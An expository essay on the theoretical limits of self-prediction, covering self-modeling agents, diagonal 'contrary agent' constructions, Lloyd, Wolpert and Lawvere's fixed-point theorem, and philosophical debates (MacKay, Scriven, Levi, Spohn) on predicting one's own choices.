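Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson found that people who explained their own behaviour relied on shared theories about what causes such behaviour, not on its actual causes. This supports the claim that human self-explanations are often confabulated. But the finding is about human psychology, and a limit on self-representation that applied equally to every physical system could not explain why people invent reasons instead of admitting that they don't know them.

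### Learning an approximate self-model

An incomplete self-model may still be good enough for making decisions. In *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard considers an agent that must decide whether to acquire more computing power. Predicting what it would choose with the extra power would help, but the agent cannot compute this with its current power in the time available. Hibbard therefore has the agent learn from its own past how its actions affect its results.

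The agent has a utility function, which scores each stage of its history between 0 and 1. Write uⱼ for the score at step j, and let γ be a discount factor between 0 and 1 that gives later scores less weight. At the current step t, the agent assigns this value to the action it took at an earlier step i:

(uᵢ + γuᵢ₊₁ + … + γᵗ⁻ⁱuₜ) / (1 − γᵗ⁻ⁱ⁺¹)

The division scales up the finite record so that it can be compared with an endless one. If γ is 0.5 and the scores since the action are 1, 0 and 1, the sum is 1.25, and dividing by 0.875 gives about 1.43. A perfect score at every step would give 2.

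The agent adds these values to its history as further observations, then looks for the program that best explains the expanded history, giving shorter programs more weight. This program models the environment and the agent together, because it has to reproduce the values as well as what the agent saw. The agent uses the program to estimate the value that would follow each available action, and takes the action with the highest estimate. It never has to simulate its future self in detail. Hibbard compares this with a finding by Diogo Ferreira, who related a chess program's playing strength to how many moves ahead it searched. That relation gives an estimate of how well an improved program will play before anyone builds it.

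If the utility function depends on the agent's model of the world, the agent's definition can become circular, because the values depend on the utilities, the utilities on the model, and the model on the values. Hibbard avoids this by calculating utilities from the model of an earlier time step. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) adds that the self-model is not circular, because an agent with a limited history and limited resources learns only approximate models.

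An agent that has never had more memory than it has now has no past examples of what more memory does for it, so it must also extrapolate from whatever smaller changes it has experienced. Hibbard notes that the resources needed to search for the best program grow exponentially with the length of the history, so a real agent would have to approximate the search as well.

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, derive an agent's limits from the fact that it is part of its environment. Their environment can run any algorithm, and every part follows the same local rule. One example is Conway's Game of Life, an endless grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. An agent is a finite group of cells. Some receive input, some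 produce output, and some hold the agent's internal state. A designer can make the agent larger, but it will always be a finite part of an unbounded world. Its internal state limits its capacity, and Lewandowski and colleagues prove that there are always sequences of inputs and outputs it cannot produce.

They give such an agent a goal called interactivity, which rewards behaviour that is complex but predictable from the agent's past. The complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Interactivity is the complexity of the agent's future behaviour minus its complexity given the past. An outsider could calculate these complexities for a finite agent by checking every candidate program, but the agent lacks the resources to do this and must estimate its interactivity from its own prediction errors. It compares the errors of a predictor that stops learning now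 with those of one that keeps learning, and the estimate is high when the difference is large.

To test this, Lewandowski and colleagues built agents that observe only their own actions. Such an agent controls everything it observes, but it does not directly observe its predictor's numerical settings or the method that adjusts them. Agents that used deep linear networks, which stack several layers of simple weighted sums, learned to produce actions that formed a slowly changing wave. A fixed predictor could predict the wave for a short time, but only one that kept learning could predict it for longer. Adding layers considerably raised these agents' interactivity. Agents with nonlinear networks failed to produce any predictable pattern, and their interactivity collapsed.

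Lewandowski and colleagues also prove that an agent pursuing this goal does worse if it stops learning, however large it is. This result depends on the goal as well as the agent's size. An agent that repeated one action forever could learn to predict itself perfectly, but its interactivity would be zero.

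## A machine that must predict its own next action

An agent that repeats one action forever can predict itself perfectly, because its forecast has no effect on what it does. Prediction becomes harder when the agent can look at the forecast before it acts.

Let P be a program that predicts agents. It takes an agent's source code and the numbers above the two buttons, and after some finite time it always outputs "left" or "right". How P works makes no difference. The recursion theorem lets a programmer write an agent that obtains its own source code, runs P on it and presses the other button:

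```
contrary(a, b):                # the numbers above the buttons
    me = my own source code    # by the recursion theorem
    forecast = P(me, a, b)
    if forecast is "left":
        press right
    otherwise:
        press left
```

P always finishes, so the agent always presses a button. It presses right if P outputs "left" and left if P outputs "right", so P is wrong about this agent whatever the numbers are.

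Therefore, no predictor that always answers is right about every agent. This does not mean that some agent is impossible to predict, because another program could run P on the contrary agent, reverse the answer, and be right every time. P might also be right about every agent anyone has built.

An agent may have a part, P, that forecasts the agent's own actions. If the agent always does the opposite of what P forecasts, every forecast is wrong. The agent's designer might try to correct P by reversing its answers, but if the agent then consults the reversed forecasts and does the opposite of those, they are wrong too.

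An agent can end up in this position even if it isn't designed to contradict its own predictions. Suppose a delivery program chooses between two equally long roads and publishes a forecast of its choice so that customers can meet the van on the way. So many customers drive to the predicted road that traffic there slows down. The program then checks the traffic and takes the other road because it is faster.

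There are only four ways in which an agent's choice between two buttons can depend on a forecast.

| What the agent does | Forecasts that come true |
|---|---|
| Presses the forecast button | "left" and "right" |
| Presses left regardless | "left" |
| Presses right regardless | "right" |
| Presses the other button | None |

The agent in the top row predicts its own actions perfectly, whatever P is. If P always outputs "left", the agent always presses left, even when the right button gives a higher reward. Accurate self-prediction is therefore easy to arrange if the agent doesn't have to choose well.

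### How long the contrary agent needs

Suppose P simulates an agent for a million steps and reports which button it presses. If the agent has pressed neither button by then, P outputs "right". Each simulated step takes ten real ones, so P needs at most about ten million steps.

When P receives the contrary agent, the simulated agent starts running its own copy of P, which starts simulating the agent again. The million simulated steps run out long before the inner copy of P finishes. P outputs "right" after about ten million steps, and the real agent then presses left. A slower predictor that simulated the agent for eleven million steps would reach the point where it presses left, and would predict its action correctly.

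If P returns an answer within t steps, the contrary agent acts within t + c steps, where c is the number of steps it needs to assemble its source code and reverse the answer. The agent also needs enough memory to store and run P. If the agent must act before P would finish, it cannot contradict P by this method.

In *A Turing test for free will*, the physicist Seth Lloyd (2013) applies the same reasoning to "deciders", meaning anything that takes in information, processes it and issues a decision. He assumes that deciders obey the laws of physics and that a Turing machine (if necessary, one that is quantum or makes random guesses) can simulate those laws. For simplicity, he considers only yes-or-no decisions.

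If deciders have no time limit, the halting problem shows that no method can determine, for every decider and every problem, whether the decider will reach a decision and what it will be. Lloyd then sets a limit of T steps, which may depend on the lengths of the decider's description and the problem, and counts a failure to answer within the limit as a "no". Running the decider for T steps now reveals any decision, but Lloyd argues that every general method for predicting these decisions must sometimes take more than T steps.

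Lloyd's proof uses a table with a row for each decider and a column for each problem. Deciders and problems are both numbered, so a decider can be given its own number as a problem. Suppose some method could work out any entry in the table within the time limit. Then a decider g could take a number k, work out what decider k decides about problem k, and give the opposite answer. Given its own number, g would have to give the opposite of its own answer, which is impossible, so no such method exists. Lloyd calls his proofs sketches, and this one leaves out the time g needs to reverse the answer. A careful version would set the limit slightly below T.

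Lloyd goes further and concludes that predicting a decision takes at least as much effort as making it. His proof supports this only for methods that must work for every decider, and only for some decisions. His own experience is a counterexample to the broader claim. For years he studied the menu at a restaurant in Santa Fe, feeling that anything was possible, and then ordered the same half plate of chile rellenos. His wife could predict his order much faster than he could decide on it, though her method would not have worked for every customer.

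The test in Lloyd's title consists of four questions that a decider puts to itself:

1. Am I a decider?
2. Do I decide by a process that a computer could in principle simulate?
3. Can I model and simulate, at least partly, my own behaviour and that of other deciders?
4. Can I predict my own decisions beforehand?

Lloyd thinks a decider that answers yes to the first three questions and no to the last is likely to believe that it has free will. A thermostat fails the test because it is too simple to model itself. A phone's operating system may pass, since it can run any program and already allocates memory to itself. Lloyd adds that anyone who answers yes to all four questions is lying. That claim is too strong unless the last question is about *all* of a decider's decisions. A universal machine may contain a routine that always presses left, and it can correctly predict what that routine will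 do.

Lloyd does not explain how to build a contrary agent in a laboratory. *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (Wani, Perales-Eceiza and colleagues, 2026) works out how to do this for experiments that a computer controls while they run. A protocol is the full set of instructions for one run, including the settings, the timing and how to read the result. The predictor is a deterministic program that takes the text of a protocol and, by a stated deadline, outputs a forecast of the result. The relevant part is a single bit, 0 or 1.

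They assume that a protocol can run the predictor on a text it supplies and use the answer to adjust the experiment during the same run. They then prove that for every such predictor, there is a protocol that records the opposite of the forecast bit. The recursion theorem gives the protocol access to its own text. The program at its core is longer than the predictor by at most a fixed number of bits. The program's running time is the predictor's allotted time, plus the time to assemble the text, plus one step. If the predictor's running time is polynomial in its length, so is the protocol's.

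Wani and colleagues propose an experiment with a single photon. A beam splitter (a half-silvered mirror) puts the photon into a superposition of two paths, a device on one path shifts its phase by φ, and a second beam splitter recombines the paths in front of two detectors. The photon reaches detector 0 with probability cos²(φ/2), so it always reaches detector 0 when φ = 0 and detector 1 when φ = π. The controller runs the predictor and then sets φ to send the photon to the detector that was not predicted.

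The photon has to stay in flight while the controller does this. If the predictor and the phase shifter together took a microsecond, the photon would have to travel about 300 metres. Wani and colleagues report no data from such an experiment. They also point out that the contradiction does not depend on quantum uncertainty, because in the ideal case the outcome is certain at either setting.

They argue that random numbers would not help the predictor, since the protocol reverses whatever bit it produces. This is true of the copy inside the experiment. But if the predictor tosses a fair coin, a separate copy outside the experiment, with its own coin, will match the result half the time.

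### Predictors that are not programs

These proofs assume that a computer can simulate the predictor. David Wolpert's *Physical limits of inference* drops that assumption. Wolpert considers all the complete histories of the universe that the laws of physics allow, whatever those laws are. A device in that universe has a setting, which includes any information and instructions it receives, and a final answer of yes or no. Because the device is part of the universe, each history determines both.

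Under Wolpert's definition, a device can infer a quantity only if it has, for each possible value, a setting that guarantees a correct answer to "Does the quantity have this value?" The answer must be correct in every history in which the device has that setting. To infer which button an agent presses, for example, the device must be able to answer both "Is it left?" and "Is it right?" Wolpert considers this strict requirement reasonable because a scientist who has really observed something can answer any such question about it.

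Suppose a device answers questions with a lamp that turns green for yes and red for no. Either colour correctly answers "Will the lamp be green?", but neither correctly answers "Will the lamp be red?", because green would mean yes when the lamp is not red, and red would mean no when it is. So no device can infer its own answer.

By the same argument, there is something outside every device that it cannot infer. If an agent is connected to the lamp so that it presses left when the lamp is red and right when it is green, then the device, whatever its setting, will be wrong about whether the agent presses left. This is the same construction as the contrary agent, but it involves no source code. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017), a later account of the theory, describes such proofs as extensions of the paradox of Epimenides, the Cretan who said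 that all Cretans were liars.

The proof holds no matter how fast or powerful the device is. Even a device that answers after the event may be wrong, because the quantity depends on its answer. Programming the correct answer into the device would not help either.

Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew all the forces and positions in nature at one instant. For this intelligence, "nothing would be uncertain" (in the translation Svozil quotes). Wolpert concludes that if such an intelligence were part of the universe, it could not be sure of predicting everything in it, even if the laws were deterministic. But he also proves that for any single quantity with at least two possible values, there could be a device that infers it, so the theorem does not identify any quantity that is unpredictable in itself.

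Wolpert then considers two devices whose settings are independent, meaning that every setting of one can occur with every setting of the other. He proves that at most one of them can infer the other's answers. If each could infer the other's, one device would have a setting that always made the two lamps match, and the other would have a setting that always made them differ. Some history would contain both settings, and in it the lamps would have to both match and differ.

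Even partial accuracy has a limit. Wolpert scores accuracy so that 1 means always right and 0 means no better than chance. If each device has two equally likely settings, statistically independent of the other's, the product of their scores cannot exceed ¼. Both devices can score ½, for example, if each always answers one of its two questions correctly and guesses at the other.

### Lawvere's fixed-point theorem

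In 1969 the mathematician F. William Lawvere found a common form for proofs of this kind and stated it in category theory, which treats many branches of mathematics in terms of maps and how they combine. *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points* restates it with ordinary sets and functions.

Let A be a set of names and Y a set of answers. Each name *a* stands for a function F_a, which takes any name and returns an answer. The theorem is that if every function from A to Y has a name in A, then every function from Y to Y has a fixed point.

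To prove this, take any map α from Y to Y, and define a function g by

g(a) = α(F_a(a)).

In other words, g takes a name, applies the function it stands for to the name itself, and changes the result by α. Since g is a function from A to Y, it has a name. Call it n, so that g and F_n are the same function. Then

F_n(n) = g(n) = α(F_n(n)),

so α leaves the answer F_n(n) unchanged.

The map that swaps left and right has no fixed point. So if the answers are "left" and "right", any way of assigning names leaves some function from A to Y without one. The following table shows this for three programs, each of which can take the text of any of the three as input.

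| Program | Given text *a* | Given text *b* | Given text *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | **left** | right | right |
| *b* | left | **left** | right |
| *c* | right | left | **right** |

Swapping the answers on the diagonal gives the row right, right, left. This row differs from *a*'s row in the first column, *b*'s in the second, and *c*'s in the third. A table with more programs would also have no row that matches its swapped diagonal.

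Now let the table contain P's forecasts for all programs. Since P always returns a forecast, some program can compute the swapped diagonal, and that program has its own row. In that row, P's forecast is wrong in the column for the program's own text. The program receives its text as input, so the proof does not need the recursion theorem.

Program texts do name every computable function if we include programs that never answer. Lawvere's theorem then gives a fixed point for every change that a program can make to another program's answer. For the swap, the fixed point is no answer, because a program that runs itself on its own text and waits to reverse the result never finishes.

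Samson Abramsky and Jonathan Zvesper show in *From Lawvere to Brandenburger-Keisler* (2010) that the only mathematical structure the argument needs is the ability to form pairs, which is needed for applying a named function to its own name.

### More policies than names

In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) consider agents that can change themselves by taking special actions. They define a policy as a function that takes the agent's whole history of actions and perceptions and returns its next action. An agent that can choose its whole next policy in one step needs a separate action for each policy it might adopt.

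There can never be enough actions for each policy to have its own. An agent with ten actions and two possible perceptions has 10 × 10 = 100 policies that respond only to the latest perception. Even if each action selected a different policy, 90 policies would have no action. Adding 90 actions would provide one for each of the original 100, but the agent would then have 100 × 100 = 10,000 policies of this kind.

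The same shortage arises when the set of actions is infinite. Suppose every policy had an action that meant "adopt this policy". Consider a policy that computes what the policy named by the agent's latest action would do now, and does something else. (If the latest action names no policy, it presses left.) This policy would also have an action that names it, but immediately after that action it would have to do something other than what it does, which is impossible.

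This slightly extends Lawvere's argument by applying a named policy to a history that ends with that name, where the original applies a function to the name alone. Yanofsky points out that the changed entries need not lie along the diagonal, as long as every row of the table contains at least one.

Wolpert found a similar shortage in devices that represent the question they are answering. Suppose such a device can answer q different questions, and its answer to each could be yes or no. It then has 2q possible states, one for each combination of question and answer. To cover all of its own states, it would need a separate question about each one, such as "Is this device answering whether it is raining, and is its answer no?", but it can answer only q questions.

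Tětek and colleagues assume, as a worst case, that an agent can make any self-modification at any time. If an agent takes one action per step, this assumption can cover only modifications that have names. A program's text could serve as its name, so that the agent can adopt any program by giving its text. Every computable policy then has a name, but so do programs that never choose an action. If a designer instead computes a list of only programs that always act, the contrary construction produces a computable policy missing from the list.

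Tětek and colleagues note that an embedded agent with a limited ability to modify itself may achieve almost any modification over a longer period. For instance, it could write its new program one character at a time, using one action per character. Its memory still limits how many policies it can adopt. An agent with 20 bits for its program can adopt at most 1,048,576 policies, but there are 2³², or more than four billion, policies that choose left or right based on five yes-or-no observations.

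### Four ways out

The contrary agent defeats predictors that always give a definite answer by obtaining that answer before it acts. But a predictor may not always give a definite answer, and the agent may not obtain the answer in time.

A designer can prevent the prediction from influencing the action. Wani and colleagues call a controller "Gödel-safe" if, during a run, the text of the current protocol has no effect on any setting that could change the result. The controller may still respond to its sensors, and it may analyse the protocol for a log or for use in later runs. They report that current systems for correcting errors in a quantum computer as it runs already meet this condition, because these systems process measurements without reading their own programs. However, a Gödel-safe system could not inspect its own queue of instructions and reschedule work when the queue became congested.

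This condition is harder to enforce than it may seem. Wani and colleagues suggest, among other measures, keeping a controller's instructions in memory that the running program cannot read. That would not be enough, because a program built by Kleene's method assembles its own text from data it carries and never reads its instruction memory. Hiding the predictor's output is not enough either if the agent has its own copy of the predictor and time to run it. The contrary agent at the start of this section, for example, receives no forecast from anyone. Even if the condition were fully met, some results would stay unpredictable, because when the phase in the photon experiment is π/2, the photon is equally likely to reach either detector.

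A predictor can also decline to answer. Lloyd notes that a decider asked about her own decisions must sometimes either be wrong or admit "I don't know". If P outputs "no forecast" for the contrary agent, P makes no mistake, even if the agent then presses a button. A forecast that the agent will do nothing is different, because the agent could refute it by pressing left. Yanofsky's "strong liar" has the same structure. It is a sentence that declares itself "false or meaningless", so calling it meaningless, as some people do to resolve the ordinary liar paradox, would make it true.

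P has no general way to determine when to decline, because by Rice's theorem it cannot always tell from an agent's program text whether the agent will act against P's prediction. P could limit its answers to cases where it can verify that the agent's choice does not depend on P, as it could for the four-line button program. But it would then also decline for many agents that it could have predicted correctly.

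The agent could instead forecast a probability. If it forecasts that left has a probability of ½, pressing either button is consistent with the forecast. But some agents have no correct forecast. Suppose an agent presses left whenever the forecast probability of left is below ½, and right otherwise. Any forecast below ½ makes left certain, and any other forecast makes right certain, so no forecast is correct. For a correct forecast to exist, the agent's probability of pressing left must change gradually with the forecast, or the agent must choose at random when the forecast is exactly ½.

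Finally, the predictor may have more time or power than the agent. A predictor that simulates eleven million steps is right about an agent that acts after ten million. Another agent could contradict this predictor by simulating it and doing the opposite, but that would take over a hundred million steps, because each simulated step takes ten. An agent with a deadline of twenty million steps could not contradict it in this way. Similarly, a device that solved the halting problem for ordinary programs could predict all of them, but an agent that could consult the device could still act against its forecasts.

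An agent cannot predict its own next action with a slower predictor, because the forecast would arrive too late. But one part of the agent can predict another. If a quick routine chooses the button without input from the rest of the program, a larger routine can compute that choice in advance, provided it starts early enough and already has the numbers the quick routine will use.

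## A person who reasons about their own deliberation

Nora has job offers from a hospital and a school, and she must accept one by Friday. If someone predicts her choice and tells her, believing the prediction may change the thinking it describes, even though, unlike the contrary agent, she doesn't want to prove anyone wrong. She also has to decide how long to think, which itself takes thought.

### Believing a prediction about oneself

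Donald MacKay, a British physicist who turned to studying the brain, raised the first problem in *On the Logical Indeterminacy of a Free Choice* (*Mind*, 1960). He assumed, for the sake of argument, that the brain was as mechanical as clockwork and that any change in a person's beliefs involved some change in her brain.

Suppose an observer records the state of Nora's brain on Thursday night and calculates that she will choose the hospital. If he says nothing, she chooses the hospital, as he predicted. If he shows her the calculation and she believes it, her brain is no longer in the state he recorded. She may still choose the hospital, but his calculation no longer shows that she will.

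Karl Popper had made a similar point about predicting machines in 1950. A machine that receives up-to-date information about its own state changes that state by receiving it. As Rummens and Cuypers note, Popper distinguished determinism as a claim about the world from predictability as something a scientist could achieve. He did not conclude that predicting machines break the laws of physics. Rummens and Cuypers similarly distinguish an observer outside the universe from a predictor embedded in it.

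The obvious reply to MacKay is that the observer could take the effect of his forecast into account. In 1954, Herbert Simon showed that a pollster can do this, as did Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani. Suppose a candidate gets a share 0.3 + 0.4p of the vote when the pollster publishes a forecast of p. If he publishes 0.4, she gets 0.46. If he publishes 0.46, she gets 0.484. To find a forecast that stays true after he publishes it, he solves p = 0.3 + 0.4p, which gives p = 0.5.

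Such a forecast exists whenever the actual share changes without jumps as the published share changes. The actual share cannot be below a forecast of 0 or above a forecast of 1, so the two must be equal for some forecast from 0 to 1.

Votes can jump in response to a forecast. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, points out that some supporters may desert a candidate as soon as a forecast shows her winning. Suppose she gets 54% after any forecast of 50% or less, but loses eight points, and so gets 46%, after any higher forecast. Then no forecast is correct, because any forecast of 50% or less is too low and any higher one is too high. If she lost only three points, a forecast of 51% would be correct.

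Scriven also notes that the pollster succeeds because he knows how people would have voted without a forecast and how forecasts affect them, while the voters know neither. A voter rich enough to run her own poll could find out both and change her vote to make the forecast's exact figure wrong.

With Nora, the observer has only one choice to predict. If hearing that she has a probability p of choosing the hospital makes her actual probability 0.3 + 0.4p, then a forecast of 0.5 is again correct, but she learns only that she is equally likely to choose either place. The observer can also make a definite forecast that allows for its effect on her. Perhaps Nora lacks confidence, and would choose the hospital if she believed she was going to, but the school otherwise. The observer can then tell her "You will choose the hospital", and he will be right if she believes him.

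MacKay replied that Nora would not be wrong to disbelieve this forecast. If she disbelieves it, she chooses the school, and the forecast is false. A tide table is different, because high tide comes at the printed time whatever she thinks of the table. The adjusted forecast is correct only if she accepts it, so she isn't obliged to believe it beforehand. MacKay concluded that her choice was logically indeterminate for her until she made it, even if an observer who kept quiet could predict it.

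P. T. Landsberg and D. A. Evans discussed what this means for free will in *Free Will in a Mechanistic Universe?* (1970), and Mackay replied to his critics in *Choice in a Mechanistic Universe* (1971). The inference from what a person can correctly believe to whether they are free looks weak. "Nora is not thinking about Portugal" may be true until someone tells her, and she could never correctly believe it while considering it, but it is still an ordinary fact about her with ordinary causes. Similarly, Nora cannot accept a forecast of her choice without affecting what it predicts, but this does not show that her choice was undetermined.

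MacKay's argument applies to Nora's choice of job only when that choice depends on whether she believes a forecast of it. Believing a forecast of her entire brain state must change that state, because the belief is part of it, but it need not change which job she chooses. If she would choose the hospital whatever anyone told her, a forecast of her choice, like the tide table, doesn't depend on her beliefs, so she can accept it.

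### A predictor and an avoider

Scriven's own argument is about a person who wants to avoid being predicted, whom he calls contrapredictive. It does not require anyone to announce a forecast. Suppose Nora's brother boasts that he always knows what she will do. She values the hospital job at 60, the school job at 50, and proving him wrong at 20. If he has predicted the hospital, the school job is worth 70 to her and the hospital job only 60. If he has predicted the school, she has even more reason to choose the hospital. Scriven requires that the value of surprising the predictor exceed the difference in value between the best option and the worst.

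She could toss a coin, which would make her brother's prediction wrong half the time. But if she knows everything he knows about her, she can work out his prediction and do the opposite.

Scriven assumes that Nora chooses rationally between options she can take, that she wants above all to falsify the prediction, and that she knows her brother's information and has time to work out what it implies about her choice. Suppose this information is true and implies that she will choose the hospital. Nora works this out and chooses the school instead. True information would then have implied something false, which is impossible. So her brother's information either contains an error or does not imply which job she will choose.

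Scriven's predictor reasons carefully and gets no answer, unlike the predictor that the contrary agent defeats. A bystander could perhaps predict both Nora and her brother, but not if Nora knew the bystander's information and wanted to falsify his prediction too. Even then, she can't always falsify both predictions. If her brother predicts the hospital and the bystander predicts the school, one of them will be right. Scriven's rule is that a person can falsify at most one fewer prediction than she has options.

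Scriven uses an experiment on himself to answer the objection that, if her brother really knew everything about her, she could do only what he predicted. A predictor guesses at random whether Scriven will turn his head left or right, and announces the guess. Scriven turns the other way. An all-knowing predictor would have had to name one of the same two directions, so there is a one in two chance that Scriven has just defied the prediction it would have made. After ten rounds, the chance that he has defied none of those predictions is 1 in 1,024.

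Scriven concludes that determinism does not imply predictability, and that psychologists could never know enough to predict all the behaviour of other psychologists. He does not think this refutes determinism, since an exact explanation of Nora's choice may be possible once she has made it.

In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), the philosopher David Lewis and Jane Richardson found a gap in the proof. They argue that the predictor's failure means little unless he had enough time to finish his calculation, and that he is certain to fail only if the avoider also had enough time to repeat it. Scriven assumes that both can have enough time. Lewis and Richardson call this assumption the Compatibility Premise.

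Suppose Nora and her brother think at the same speed and neither has any shortcuts. Nora has to go through his reasoning and then reverse the result, so she needs at least a minute more than he does. But his reasoning has to cover hers, so he also needs at least a minute more than she does, and no pair of times is long enough for both of them. If he has ten hours and she has nine, he finishes and she doesn't, so his prediction is correct. If she has eleven hours instead, he runs out of time and can only guess.

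Lewis and Richardson think the premise is easy to accept by accident, because "both can do enough calculation" has two meanings. For any given avoider, there could be a predictor with enough time, and for any given predictor, there could be an avoider with enough time. It doesn't follow that the same predictor and avoider could both have enough time against each other. Giving Nora unlimited time doesn't help Scriven either, because her brother could then have unlimited time too, and each would wait for the other forever.

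They reject the premise partly because it leads to Scriven's conclusion, but that reason is unlikely to persuade Scriven. A more direct reason is that his third condition cannot hold if determinism is true and Nora's brother knows all the relevant facts and laws. What he knows then implies her choice, so she cannot work out everything it implies about that choice in time to do the opposite. Doing so would falsify something that follows from truths. Scriven's proof works if the brother has incomplete information, but that is an ordinary kind of unpredictability.

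Nora, like a program that simulates its own run, can predict her choice before she makes it only if she finds a shortcut, such as remembering that she has always hated schools.

### Whether deliberation crowds out prediction

A shortcut may give Nora only a rough expectation, such as a 70% chance that she will choose the hospital. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi deny that she can rationally have even a rough expectation while she is deciding. In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), Rabinowicz distinguishes a weak version of their thesis, that a person who is choosing does not give any of her options a probability of zero or one, from the strong version they defend, that she gives them no probabilities at all.

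Levi's thesis covers only the options a person is choosing between now. On Monday, Nora may therefore say that there is a 70% chance she will choose the hospital on Friday. On Friday, she has the same evidence and remembers how she arrived at the figure, but she has to give it up. Rabinowicz suggests that a defender of the thesis could make this less strange by dividing the mind into modules. The part of Nora that assesses evidence could keep the figure, while the part that chooses would have no access to it.

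The main argument for the strong thesis comes from betting. Suppose a ticket costs 90 and pays 200 if it rains. Someone equally willing to buy or sell it has a betting rate for rain of 90/200, or 0.45, and on this view that is also her probability. A betting rate is a ratio, so it should stay the same when the price and the payout both double.

Spohn argued that nobody has such a rate for her own options. In Rabinowicz's reconstruction, only the net gain matters, which is the payout minus the price. Suppose Nora values the hospital job at 60 and the school job at 50, and is certain that she will do whatever is best for her. She is offered a ticket that costs 90 and pays 105 if she chooses the school. The gain of 15 would make the school job worth 65, so she buys the ticket and chooses the school. If the ticket instead costs 1 and pays 9, the gain of 8 would make the school job worth only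 58, so she declines it. She therefore buys at a rate of 0.86 and refuses at 0.11, while someone with a fixed probability of 0.5 would do the opposite. No single betting rate explains both decisions, so if probabilities are betting rates, Nora has no probability for choosing the school.

The calculation is correct, but it assumes Nora is certain that she will do what is best. Before anyone offers her a ticket, the hospital job is best, so her certainty already commits her to predicting that she will choose it. The argument that she can make no predictions about her choice therefore relies on a prediction about that choice.

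A more general reply is that betting is a bad way to measure this kind of probability because the bet changes it. The probability could still have existed before the bet, just as a bath has a temperature before a hot thermometer warms it. Rabinowicz notes that one may reject such a tight connection between probabilities and bets, though he accepts it for the sake of examining the arguments. James Joyce, also writing in 2002, objected that Levi relied on a flawed model of how to measure belief. Joyce argued that a person's beliefs about her own decisions are self-fulfilling, so it is not mysterious that she can hold them while deciding.

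Spohn and Levi also argue that probabilities for one's own options are useless. To choose, Nora needs to know what would follow from taking each job, not how likely she is to take it. This may be right about the choice itself, but she can use the probability for other things. If a landlord near the hospital asks on Thursday whether to hold a flat for her, an answer of 70% would help the landlord decide.

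She may even be committed to a probability for her own choice without having assigned one. Rabinowicz shows that two pairs of conditional probabilities are enough to fix it. Suppose Nora thinks she is 80% likely to move house if she takes the hospital job and 20% likely if she doesn't. She also thinks it is 80% likely that she took the job if she turns out to have moved, and 20% likely if she turns out not to have. Let h be the probability that she takes the job and m the probability that she moves. Then h = 0.2 + 0.6m and m = 0.2 + 0.6h, and the only solution is h = m = 0.5. To avoid having a probability for her choice, she would have to give up at least one of the four judgements.

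Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, argues that the thesis would cause serious problems for conditional probabilities. The usual formula for the probability of moving house given the hospital job divides the probability of both by the probability of taking the job. If Nora has no probability for taking the job, the formula has nothing to divide by, and the same gap would appear whenever anybody deliberated. Rabinowicz is less worried, because a theory can treat conditional probabilities as basic and leave gaps where the unconditional ones would be. Vavova, commenting on Hájek, summarizes him as holding that the thesis has absurd consequences and only bad arguments in its favour. Levi's *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* defends the thesis against Rabinowicz.

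The weak thesis is harder to dismiss. If Nora is certain that she will choose the hospital, her probability of choosing the school is zero, and the formula for the probability of any outcome given that choice divides zero by zero. She then needs some other way to think about the school job. Formal agents that can prove what they will do have a similar problem.

Even a person who is certain she will do something may not have decided to do it. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) describes a volunteer with a brain chip that lets neuroscientists control his thoughts. They tell him they will send him for a walk at lunchtime. He believes them and so predicts that he will walk, but he has not decided to. A decision also gives a person a view of her future, but she bases that view on her reasons for acting, whereas a prediction is based on evidence of what is likely. Nora may therefore expect to choose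 the hospital and still have to decide whether she should.

Her expectations may properly affect that decision. If she knows that she gives up evening courses after a month, she has some reason not to choose a job that requires one. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) defends the use of such predictions, but holds that she should also give some weight to what she would do if she were fully rational and strong-willed, because otherwise she could excuse any failing by predicting it.

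### Deciding how long to deliberate

Nora could spend another day finding out about the jobs. Suppose the first day of research would improve her choice by 4 units on average, the second by 2 and the third by 1, and each day of her time is worth 1.5 units. She should stop after two days. But she doesn't know these figures, and estimating them might take a morning. Whether to spend the morning is another decision, which she could also spend time on.

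Lin (2014) observes that people do stop at some point in daily life, and that the difficulty is to explain why stopping there is rational. The economists Philippe Mongin and Bernard Walliser examined the regress in 1988, and Mongin's *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?* (2000) gives a simple model of it. At the first level, an agent looks for the rule that picks the best action in each possible situation. Following a rule has a cost, so at the second level she looks for the rule that is best after subtracting that cost. Finding this second rule also has a cost, which is counted only at the third level, and so on, with each level leaving its own cost to the next.

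Mongin thinks a regress is harmless if the recommendations stop changing at some level, but he shows that they may never stop. Suppose a rule takes more effort to follow the more decisions it can lead to. Nora's best rule might be to choose the hospital if night shifts there are rare and the school if they are frequent. To follow it, she has to find out how frequent the shifts are. If they are rare, "choose the hospital" leads to the same job without the effort of finding out, and if they are frequent, so does "choose the school". At the second level, one of these simpler rules therefore replaces the original. But which of them is better depends on the shifts, so picking the right one also requires her to find out. The third level then replaces this method of picking for the same reason, and the recommendations never stop changing.

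The result depends on its assumptions about costs, and Mongin says he has an argument against optimization, not an impossibility theorem. One way to make the process settle is to optimize for a few levels and then follow a fixed routine. Nora could decide to think about the jobs until Wednesday without considering whether Wednesday is the right day. Mongin accepts that this ends the regress, but such a person is no longer optimizing.

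*How to Decide How to Decide How to* (Lipman, 1991) comes to a more favourable conclusion by asking a different question. Lipman begins with a choice between \$100 and a prize that depends on a 500-digit number. The prize is nothing if the number is prime and \$200 if it isn't. A person who can see the number has all the information she needs, but she may not know what it implies. Lipman therefore treats her as uncertain between two possibilities, even though one of them is mathematically impossible, and she eliminates possibilities by calculating.

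She now has more options than taking one prize or the other. She can run a test on a computer and then choose. She may not know how long the test takes, so she can read about tests first. She may then be unsure which book to read, which adds options for reducing that uncertainty. Lipman asks whether this list of options can ever be complete. A complete list would include every way of reducing her uncertainty about the options on it. It would be a fixed point, because looking for ways to reduce her uncertainty about those options would add nothing new to the list.

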